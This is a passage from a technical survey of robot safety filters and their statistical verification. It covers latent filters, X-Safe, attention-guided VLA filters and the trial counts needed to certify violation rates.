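The region also reflects one person's idea of safety. If two people disagree, the researchers suggest calculating a region for each person and having the robot avoid both. Missing examples are a greater problem. In another simulation, all the error states came from flights that started on one side of the room, and the miss rate rose steeply when more flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the examples came from that other side, the rate stayed near the intended 5%.

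### When the code leaves out the hazard

A filter can achieve a low miss rate by refusing nearly every action, and a latent filter may be unable to achieve one any other way. If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same code, any filter that uses only this code, however good its classifier, must accept the same action in both or refuse it in both. World models are prone to this problem because they are trained to predict the next code, and a detail that is vital for safety can be unimportant for that prediction.

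Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the problem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Two recorded codes are almost never exactly equal, so they sorted similar codes into 100 groups and similar actions into nine. Each combination of a code group and an action group is a cell. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to stop the hazard. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazard. They prove that this is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

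One experiment compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal. The ball's position and speed were always available, but a randomly placed block was visible only in the camera image. In the first design, the classifier used the latent code of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model also learned from the safety labels. The third added a separate encoder that learned only from the safety labels. Each design's filter had a threshold calibrated to miss 2% of hazards.

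| | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards involving the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached (where a route existed) | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The refusal rates are lower than the overlaps because the trained classifiers use the exact code and can make different decisions for codes in the same group. The overlap also depends on the number of groups. With 200 groups instead of 100, it falls to 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a filter will refuse.

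All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the first accepted 15% of those caused by the block. It accepted few wall hazards because it could avoid the walls using the ball's position, and this offset its inability to detect the block hazards. To confirm this, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the one with the separate encoder distinguished 86%.

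With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37% to 6% of runs, and collisions with the block from 11% to 1%. The other two filters cut wall collisions to at most 1% of runs, but they stopped the ball in most runs. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, so the 2% does not strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

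### Safety rules in words

An encoder trained on labels for one hazard may need retraining for another. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried to avoid this with a filter that takes a rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". They used the encoder of π0.5, an existing VLA, to combine the camera images, the rule and the arm's position in one code, so the same scene can have a high value under one rule and a low value under another.

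The experiments compared this general filter with separate filters for each rule, in 50 simulated scenes per task. In the stacking tasks, the rule specified which block to grasp next, and the unfiltered controller always reached for a wrong block.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Separate filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Wiping a table | Collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
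| Stacking three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks | Correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

One filter can apparently cover several related rules about as well as separate filters, although neither approach reliably prevented collisions. The filters also made the robot much less useful. With the general filter, the success rate for moving a block fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped off the table fell from 62% to 6%.

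New rules gave mixed results. Tabbara and colleagues had the controller approach either the forbidden object or one that the rule did not mention. With familiar objects in the block-moving task, the robot touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With new objects, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the rule made little difference. The robot handled new colours better, still grasping three blocks in the correct order in 82% of runs, but with four blocks its success rate fell from 64% to 44%.

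These filters still learned from distances supplied by the simulator. To train one on spills or unstable stacks, someone would have to label failures for every rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could label these failures, using 500 images and rules about objects the robot must not disturb. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures. If a filter learned from those labels, nearly half of the failures in its training data would be marked safe.

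## What happens when the policy proposes a move outside the envelope?

When the policy proposes an action outside the envelope, the safety filter has to send the motors a different command. That command affects how safe the robot is and whether it finishes its task.

### Four responses to the same move

Suppose a robot's hand is approaching an upright board and has 4 cm of safety margin left. A control barrier function lets the hand use at most half of this margin per step, so it may move up to 2 cm forward. The policy proposes moving 4 cm forward and 3 cm left.

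| Response | Forward | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Switch to a fallback controller that backs away | −2 cm | 0 cm |
| Move to the nearest permitted action | 2 cm | 3 cm |
| Shorten the move along its own direction | 2 cm | 1.5 cm |

If the hand stops, the policy gets nearly the same camera image at the next step and will probably propose much the same move, so the hand can stay there until somebody intervenes. A fallback controller moves the hand away from that position, but the policy may steer it straight back.

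Projection replaces the proposed move with the nearest permitted one, which removes only the excess forward motion. If the policy keeps proposing the same move, the hand slides along the board by 3 cm a step and may get round the end of it. Shortening, a form of action masking, keeps the direction of the proposed move. The hand goes 1.5 cm to the left, then 0.75 cm, and never more than 3 cm in total, as it approaches the point where the policy's straight line meets the border.

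### Calculating the nearest permitted action

For an action u and a barrier function h, projection solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to g · u ≥ −γh

The vector g is the gradient of h, which gives the rate at which h changes as the hand moves in each direction. For a small move, g · u is the change in h, so the condition lets h fall by at most the share γ. With a single condition, the answer has a simple formula, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use to save computing time. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with

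u = u_policy + g × (−γh − g · u_policy) / ‖g‖²

In the example, h is 4 cm, γ is 0.5, and g is −1 in the forward direction and 0 sideways. The proposed move would reduce h by 4 cm, which is 2 cm too much. The formula shortens the forward motion by 2 cm and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. An arm that must keep several of its parts away from several objects has many such conditions. A numerical solver finds the nearest action that meets them all.

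A projected action lies on the border of the permitted set. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *X-Safe* that the policy then often has to work from positions close to a collision, which is difficult. Their filter shortens the motion instead of projecting it.

### How X-Safe builds its envelope

X-Safe works on the arm's joint angles. For an arm with seven joints, each position of the whole arm is one point in a seven-dimensional space. Obstacles have complicated shapes in this space, and usually nobody can write them down. But a physics simulator can quickly check whether a given set of joint angles causes a collision. For each proposed action, X-Safe does the following:

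1. It starts with a box that contains all the joint positions the arm may move to in one step.
2. It draws 1,024 random positions from the box and adds 28 around the current and proposed positions. It tests each one in a simulated copy of the scene to see whether the arm would hit itself or an object.
3. If few enough positions collide, it accepts the region.
4. Otherwise, it searches from the colliding positions back towards the current one for free positions, and cuts the region with flat planes there. It then tests the smaller region in the same way, for up to 12 rounds.
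5. It shortens the proposed motion to fit the remaining region, a flat-sided shape called a polytope.

The shortening is stricter than in the board example. X-Safe compares how far the polytope and the original box extend in the direction of the move. If the polytope reaches only a third as far as the box, every move in that direction shrinks to a third of its length, even one that would already have fitted inside the polytope. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle.

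If the region still fails the test after 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. This usually takes the arm away from whatever is nearest.

### X-Safe on two robot arms

The main test used a simulated Franka Panda arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that generates motions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL, an existing filter that corrects actions using reachable sets for a simplified model of the arm. They ran X-Safe for 200 episodes of up to 2,000 time steps.

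| | Task success | Time steps in collision | Average length in steps | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 | 0% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 | 54.2% |

X-Safe cost the policy 7 percentage points of success and RAIL cost it 20. The collision figures are shares of time steps, so they don't show how many runs included a collision. At 0.04%, the 200 runs contained about 85 time steps in collision. (Beaudin and colleagues give 0.04% in their table but 0.02% in their text.)

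X-Safe used its fallback controller in only 4% of time steps, but replacing it with one that just stopped the arm lowered the success rate from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The researchers also tested a real arm, a UFactory xArm7, with a policy that worked from camera images. The policy had learned a pick-and-place task from 100 demonstrations without an obstacle, and they then put a cylinder in its usual path. Without the filter, it succeeded in 13 of 25 runs but hit something in every run. With the filter, it succeeded in 11 of 25 and hit nothing. The difference of two successes means little, but the filter raised the average time of a successful run from 54 to 97 seconds. Some filtered runs failed because the policy repeatedly pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback controller pushed it away again.

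On this arm, X-Safe also switched to the fallback controller whenever an action came very close to the polytope's border. There were also no collisions in a further 20 runs, with the obstacle's position estimated from a camera and its size increased by 2 mm. In another demonstration, a person steering the arm deliberately tried to hit things, and the filter prevented this.

Adapting X-Safe to a new arm takes little extra work, because it requires only a geometric description of the arm and a collision checker. But X-Safe also needs an up-to-date simulated copy of the scene, and it assumes that objects stay still while the arm moves. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and hazards such as spills to future work.

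### What X-Safe's guarantee covers

If a polytope passes the test, the guarantee is

P(unsafe share of the polytope's volume > ε) ≤ δ

With ε set to 2% and δ to 0.5%, the filter is meant to ensure, with at least 99.5% confidence, that no more than 2% of a polytope's volume is unsafe. Over n actions, the chance that at least one polytope exceeds this limit is at most nδ.

Even if only 2% of the polytope's volume is unsafe, the probability that the robot's next action is unsafe can be much higher. The two figures would be closely related if the policy picked positions at random from the whole polytope, but a policy that reaches for a can picks positions near the can. If the unsafe 2% is also near the can, the policy could choose an unsafe position nearly every time. The unsafe region can also be wide. In seven dimensions, a box-shaped corner with 2% of a box's volume extends along 57% of each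 edge.

Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the action is chosen uniformly from the polytope. They consider this reasonable because the filter takes only one action from each polytope, but that doesn't make the choice uniform. Their other two arguments are better. The 28 extra samples check the area around the proposed motion, and the measured collision rate was far below 2%, but that rate is evidence about these policies and tasks and doesn't follow from the theorem. Even with a uniform choice, 2% per step would allow about 21 unsafe actions in a run of 1,057 steps.

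A direct check of the chosen motion would help. In *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning*, Werner, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed the algorithm that X-Safe adapts. They also test closely spaced points along the finished path, cut away any collisions they find and plan again. X-Safe's published algorithm doesn't check the shortened motion in this way. Its fallback moves also lack the guarantee, because they lead to the centre of a polytope that has just failed its test.

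The number of samples raises another question. The statistical test comes from Werner, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space*. It accepts a region if the share of colliding samples is at most (1 − τ)ε, where τ sets how far the observed share must lie below the limit. With X-Safe's τ of 0.5, the threshold is 1%, or 10 of 1,024 samples. The proof requires at least

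2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²) = 2 × 5.298 / (0.02 × 0.25) ≈ 2,120 samples

The algorithm may run the test several times to produce one polytope, so it also divides δ among the rounds. This raises the required sample size to about 2,320 in the first round and 4,310 in the twelfth.

Beaudin and colleagues state the bound and list 1,024 samples, but don't explain why this differs from the number the bound requires. The 1,024 may refer only to the positions used for placing cuts, which the original algorithm counts separately from the test samples. If the test does use 1,024, the formula gives a δ of about 7.7% rather than the intended 0.5%. But the formula is conservative. A direct calculation shows that a region with exactly 2% of its volume unsafe would pass one such test about 0.8% of the time, although repeated rounds increase that chance. The assumption of a uniform choice is the more serious weakness.

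### Filters for vision-language-action models

A filter for a VLA also has to distinguish the objects the robot should touch from those it should avoid. If the instruction is to put a bowl on a plate, the bowl is the target and the cup beside it is an obstacle. Once the robot holds the bowl, the plate becomes the target. Some filters use a separate vision-language model to identify the obstacles, but this is slow, so they do it only once, at the start.

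In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that they could read the target from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, small components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. In π0.5, one of these heads consistently gave most weight to the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter adds up this head's weights over recent images and treats the object with the highest weight for its size as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object has a clear lead, the filter avoids all of them.

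The filter encloses the hand and each object in an ellipsoid, and updates the objects' positions at every step. For each obstacle, it uses the barrier function

h = distance between the centres along n − extent of the hand along n − extent of the obstacle along n

Here, n is a direction that the filter adjusts as the hand moves, and each extent runs from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge. If h is positive, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids, so they can't touch. The filter then finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition for every obstacle. Excluding the time to run the VLA, all this takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

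Park and colleagues tested the filter with π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, to which they added moving ones. They compared it with a filter that got the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it. These are averages over four groups of tasks:

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Task success, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Task success, moving obstacle |
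|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 56% | 76% | 69% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Attention-guided | 27% | 69% | 27% | 69% |

With still obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than one with perfect information. With moving obstacles, it did much better, although the robot still collided in more than a quarter of runs, partly because the filter protects only the hand, so the elbow and upper arm can hit things.

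In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. In a different set of simulated tasks, most with moving obstacles, this cut collisions from 66% to 27% of runs and raised collision-free successes from 29% to 50%. A small real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

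In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. The filter calculates a barrier function for all the free space around the robot and checks it at many points on the arm, adding points around any object the robot picks up. In SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The guarantee holds only if the cameras never underestimate an obstacle.

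Sometimes no action satisfies every condition. Park and colleagues' filter then stops the hand, while Agarwal's carries out the policy's original action and logs it. Carrying out the original action may be acceptable in an experiment, but it removes the protection just when the robot is most likely to need it. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

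### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

In the sponge task, the filter's corrections pushed the hand off the demonstrated route, and one of the two VLAs then finished only 1 of 20 runs. Such errors can build up because the policy is likely to propose a poor move from an unfamiliar state. The filter may have to correct that move too, pushing the hand further from the states the policy was trained on.

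Huang and colleagues designed their more varied demonstrations to address this, and call the method InteR-VLA. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 extra ones of a single kind. The table gives the share of 20 real runs, all with the filter on, that succeeded without a collision. GR00T N1.5 is the second VLA.

| Extra demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
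|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The variety of the extra demonstrations mattered more than their number. With only 50 of them, π0.5 still succeeded in 50% to 60% of sponge runs if the demonstrations were varied. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 sponge demonstrations in which the arm avoided an obstacle, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

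They also prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the policy will encounter if they are closer to it than the ordinary demonstrations are. This is little help in advance, because nobody knows where the filter will push the robot until it runs. The practical advice is to vary in the demonstrations whatever the filter is likely to change, which for collision avoidance is the route.

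The other remedy is to run the filter during training. This suits policies that learn by trial and error in simulation, because their training then includes the corrected states. Yang and colleagues did this in CBF-RL and also penalised the policy whenever the filter intervened. They compared several versions in 1,000 simulated rooms, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

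| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection, apparently because it had come to rely on the corrections. The penalty alone gave nearly the same result as the penalty and filter combined, but the combination did better when the researchers added random errors to the robot's motion, at 91.7% compared with 87.6%.

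Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, but caught its feet and stumbled there when it ran a policy without the safety training. Yang and colleagues do not report a collision rate for the real robot.

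The reason given for turning the filter off after training is that a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. But in the simulated rooms, 7.3% of runs failed without the filter and 1% failed with it. This is a good reason to keep the filter on after training if the robot can run it.

### Choosing among the policy's own proposals

A filter could also avoid unfamiliar states by sampling several actions from the policy and picking a safe one. Many VLAs are partly random, so they can propose different actions in the same situation. The filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) chooses from up to 16 proposals, each covering half a second of motion. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes an object it should leave alone, presses too hard or tilts what it is carrying too far.

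Bolla first used an exact copy of the simulator to predict what each proposed move would do. In one set of long tasks, the share of safe runs with π0.5 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Bolla then trained six neural networks, called critics, to predict danger without the simulator.

The critics were better at recognizing dangerous situations than at judging which proposed action was safer. Given one unsafe and one safe case from different situations, the best critic gave the unsafe case the higher danger score about 86% of the time. A critic that received no information about the proposed action did equally well, so the score mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was. When the critics compared proposals for the same situation, they were right only 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations had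 both safe and unsafe proposals, so more such examples might help.

Choosing a safe proposal also requires more accurate measurements than detecting an unsafe one. When the object positions Bolla gave to the exact simulator were typically off by 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe proposals almost perfectly. But where the policy's first proposal was unsafe and a safe one was available, the simulator picked a safe one only 61% of the time, down from 100%. A random choice would have been safe 28% of the time.

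This matters for latent safety filters too, because their fallback controllers also have to rank actions in a single situation. Bolla did not test those filters, but a high detection score alone would not show that the controllers choose good actions.

Asking for more proposals also has limits, because in more than 40% of the situations where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. The filter therefore had two simple fallback motions, lifting the hand and lifting it away from the nearest object. With the exact simulator to check them, these two motions alone came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate in one set of tasks and 3.5 in the other. The full filter took 5 to 8 seconds on average when it had to compare alternatives, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

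## How is an envelope checked before the robot is used?

Several of the filters described so far still let the robot collide. A learned value function can be wrong in some states, and a simulator can differ from the real robot. Engineers therefore have to test the policy, the filter and the fallback controller together before the robot goes near people. The simplest test is to run the robot many times and count the violations.

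### A test without failures

The reasoning is the same as for the coin that never landed tails. After n independent trials without a violation, engineers can claim a violation probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an ε of 1% takes 299 trials and an ε of 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of trials at this confidence is about 3/ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials. The result is a failure rate per trial, which engineers still have to convert into failures per hour.

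The number of trials does not depend on how complicated the robot is. A humanoid needs the same 299 trials as a cart, so the test also works for robots with too many state variables for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

Engineers can allow for a few violations if they plan more trials. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, they need 473 trials if they accept one violation and 628 if they accept two. They have to choose how many violations to accept before testing starts. If they plan 299 trials, see one violation and only then extend the test to 473, the robot gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence drops to about 92%.

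### Independent trials under the right conditions

Suppose the 299 trials consist of 13 volunteers who each walk past the robot 23 times, and the robot always fails with one person in ten because of how that person walks. The chance that none of the 13 volunteers walks that way is about 25%, so a robot with a 10% violation rate would pass about one such test in four. It would almost never pass a test of 299 trials with 299 different people. Repeated runs with the same person, on the same floor or with the same arrangement of furniture therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

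The trials also have to be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. Clean runs on a dry floor are no evidence about a wet floor. Engineers often pick difficult cases by hand, which is a good way to find faults, but 299 clean runs on hand-picked cases do not give a value for ε because nobody knows how often such cases occur.

### Repairing and testing again

If the robot fails, the engineers will probably retrain the policy and test it again. The earlier trials no longer count, because they tested a different policy. The failed case can't serve as a test either if the engineers used it for retraining.

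Even with new trials each time, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A robot with a violation rate just above 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials. If ten repairs in a row leave that rate unchanged, the chance that at least one of the ten versions passes is 40%. To keep the overall risk at δ over at most m attempts, engineers can use a stricter value for each:

δ per attempt = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

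For ten attempts and an overall δ of 5%, this is about 0.5%, and each attempt needs 525 clean trials instead of 299.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives this correction for a related problem, choosing the best of several finished policies. Its example is 100 copies of the same policy, each tested separately. The results differ only by chance, so picking the best one means picking the luckiest test. If each test gave a correct upper limit on the failure rate exactly 95% of the time, the lowest of the 100 limits would be correct only 0.6% of the time.

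### Replacing real trials with simulated ones

Few laboratories can run a humanoid 2,995 times near people, so most large tests take place in simulation. Vincent and colleagues treated each simulator run as one random result, which let them use standard statistics to put an upper limit on the failure probability of any robot or policy. Their method assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real robot's behaviour exactly, including its random variation. They acknowledge that neither assumption will ever hold exactly.

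The statistical test was checked on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its body at a normal height. The test was supposed to accept a policy only if it succeeded at least 70% of the time, with at most a 20% chance of accepting a worse one. It was applied 1,000 times to each of 20 policies, using ten runs each time. It accepted each policy that fell short of the 70% requirement at most 20% of the time.

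An allowance is added to the failure limit to cover differences between simulation and reality. If the real failure probability is at most two percentage points higher than the simulated one, 299 simulated runs without a failure support a limit of 3% instead of 1%. More simulated runs can reduce the 1% but not the two-point allowance. In a further experiment, the random variation in the robot's starting position was changed after the test, and the limits stayed valid as long as the change in the failure rate was within the allowance.

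Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance may be hard to choose. There is little point in measuring it from failures on the real robot, because 149 real trials without a failure would already show, with 95% confidence, that the real failure rate is at most 2%. Simulation is still useful for finding faults without running the real robot, but the final claim can be no stronger than the evidence that the simulator is accurate.

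### A loop of training and testing

An ordinary test only accepts or rejects a finished policy. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, also use the failures for training. Their method produces a policy together with a region of starting states from which the robot should stay within limits on its position, angles and speeds:

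1. Engineers derive a small region from a simplified linear model of the robot. For this model, they can prove that a simple linear controller keeps the robot inside.
2. A program picks representative starting states from the region and adds random disturbances. It trains the policy on these cases with an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of the network, scores each copy on whole runs and shifts the network towards the copies that did well.
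3. The program tests the policy on new random cases. A case is a counterexample if the robot breaks a limit or performs worse than a minimum set from the training cases.
4. If there are counterexamples, the program adds them to the training cases, retrains the policy and starts the test again from zero.
5. If the policy passes, the program stretches the region along one axis and repeats the training and testing. If it cannot find a policy that passes for the larger region, it returns to the last successful one and tries the next axis. It stops when it can't extend any axis.

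The loop of training, testing and adding counterexamples comes from *SMC-ES* (2026), by Curcio and other colleagues. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) later reused it. According to that second paper, one advantage of scoring whole runs is that training still works when the controller acts very often. Reinforcement learning struggles in that case because consecutive states are nearly identical.

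Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1%, so by the zero-failure formula they needed 459 cases without a failure. They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor, and compared it with four policies trained by reinforcement learning, three of which had extra safety measures.

| | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 |
| Final region compared with the original one | 6.14 times as large | 224.04 times as large |
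| Violations with the new method, either region | 0% | 0% |
| Violations with reinforcement learning, original region | 3–14% | 5–48% |
| Violations with reinforcement learning, final region | 7–20% | 15–54% |

If the enlargement factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by about 57% per axis on average. The quadrotor's factor is larger mainly because its region has 12 axes instead of four.

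The factors also compare regions with different kinds of guarantee. The proof for the original region covers every state in it, but only for the linear controller and the linear model. The test of the final region uses a more realistic simulator, but allows violations from up to 1% of starting states. The original region makes up less than 0.5% of the quadrotor's final region, so a policy could fail everywhere in the original region and still meet the 99% claim. Curcio and colleagues report a test on the original region with no violations, but they don't say whether they ran it with the final policy.

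Restarting the test after each repair is correct, but the paper does not mention a stricter δ for repeated attempts. The procedure keeps enlarging the region until a test fails, which makes a lucky pass near the end more likely. Testing the final policy once more on 459 new cases would resolve this with little extra work.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven. The new method used up to 1,000 processor cores for about 2.5 hours on the cart and 14 hours on the quadrotor. The other policies trained for about 4 and 10 hours on a single core, and might have done better with the same resources.

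### From the simulator to the hardware

Curcio and colleagues then tested two of their policies and, for comparison, the linear controller on a real cart and a real quadrotor. They had trained one policy with random errors in its observations and actions, and the other without. In some runs, a powerful fan blew at the robot.

On the cart, the policy trained with errors settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from every starting position, with or without the fan. The policy trained without them took 14 to 19 seconds in still air, and the linear controller took 19 to 20. The quadrotor also flew most smoothly and accurately under the policy trained with errors. It could not complete the course with the linear controller when the fan was on.

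These results are encouraging, but the paper reports too few hardware runs to support a violation rate of 1%. Both learned policies had passed the simulated test with no violations, so the test did not predict how differently they would perform on the real cart.

The policies from the first stage of training, before the verified region grew, are a clearer warning. The one trained without errors failed to keep the real pole up, and neither first-stage policy got the quadrotor around the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving to hardware, and suggest using its size to judge whether a policy is ready. They may be right, but the later policies had also trained for longer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of longer training from that of a larger region.

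### Testing a learned envelope

We can use the same statistics to check an envelope that a neural network has learned. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) studies networks that approximate the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Its main example has three cars that must not collide. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine state variables, too many to compute V on a grid.

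To allow for the network's errors, engineers raise the threshold on V above zero, which makes the envelope smaller. They then draw random starting states from the envelope, simulate the learned fallback controller from each one and count the collisions.

An earlier version of the test required a count of zero. A few isolated errors in the network could then force engineers to shrink the whole envelope, and running more simulations made this worse because they turned up more errors. Lin and Bansal instead accept k failures in N runs and calculate the ε that this result supports:

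Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure formula. For the three cars, accepting failures increased the volume of the envelope from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. The lower level permits 26 times as many violations, though Lin and Bansal call the decrease small. Whether the larger envelope is worth the added risk depends on how often the cars meet.

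They set δ to 10⁻¹⁶. At that confidence, a safety level of 99.999% takes about 3.7 million clean runs, which is feasible only in a fast simulator. But engineers can then compare a thousand thresholds, and the chance that any of them passes wrongly is still at most 10⁻¹³.

### When the robot also has to guess a person's intentions

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, applied this test to a filter that uses what the robot has learned about a person. In the example, a car meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine places. The filter assigns a probability to each possibility, updates it as the person moves, and guards only against movements that fit the possibilities still above a set probability. The state has 18 variables, including these probabilities.

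In 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause collisions, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored the probabilities, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The opponent had learned to move in ways that kept the car from telling what kind of road user it was.

Hu then ran 20,000 simulations to certify the filter and counted 438 failures. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, this supports a safety level of 97.34%. In 338 of the failures, the car had ruled out a movement that the person then made. A stricter threshold on V would have raised the safety level but would have shrunk the envelope everywhere, including where the car usually guesses correctly.

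Hu trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the car's guesses would prove correct. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starts. Of 20,000 new runs from the remaining starts, 107 failed, which supports a safety level of 99.21%. The car still needs a plan for the rejected starts, such as handing control to the driver or switching to a more cautious filter. The guarantee applies only to encounters with this one simulated opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

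### A guarantee for one calibration set

Lin and Bansal also prove that their test and split conformal prediction are two forms of the same method. This helps because the usual conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In the hospital example, about one hospital in ten would have true coverage below 92%, although the target was 95%.

To get a guarantee for the calibration set they actually have, engineers can run the usual procedure with a stricter miscoverage rate. In place of α, they use

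α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

The true coverage is then at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. As in Ma and colleagues' formula, the square-root term allows for chance in the sample. For α = 5% and δ = 1%, the stricter rate is above zero only with more than 921 calibration runs. With 2,000 runs, it is about 1.6%, so the engineers set the region's size by the 32nd largest error. The ordinary procedure would use the 100th largest.

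The square-root formula is simple but wasteful, because it protects against a misleading sample at every possible threshold when the engineers use only one. Engineers who can calculate a binomial sum have little reason to use the formula, because they can choose the rank directly, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues did. With 2,000 runs, Lin and Bansal's sum allows the 78th largest error, and the method works with as few as 90 runs. Vincent and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to limit a robot's costs and find it considerably tighter than recent alternatives.

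### Proving that a barrier function is valid

A statistical test always leaves some states unchecked. For a control barrier function, engineers can sometimes prove that every state in the envelope has an acceptable action, even when the function is a neural network.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks an envelope by enclosing curves between straight lines. Many networks use the function tanh, which is curved. For inputs y between 0 and 1, tanh(y) lies between 0.76y and y. At y = 0.5, these lines give a range from 0.38 to 0.5, and the true value is 0.46. For inputs between 0 and 0.5, the lower line can be steeper, at 0.92y, which makes the gap between the lines much narrower.

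The method divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in more dimensions. In each one, it passes linear bounds through every layer of the network to bound the barrier function and its slope, then combines these with similar bounds on the robot's equations of motion. If the lowest value these bounds allow still meets the barrier condition, the condition holds throughout the triangle. If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the triangle at its longest edge and tries again. It can also prove that a barrier function is invalid.

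Vertovec and colleagues verified six barrier functions completely. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works on the exact nonlinear conditions.

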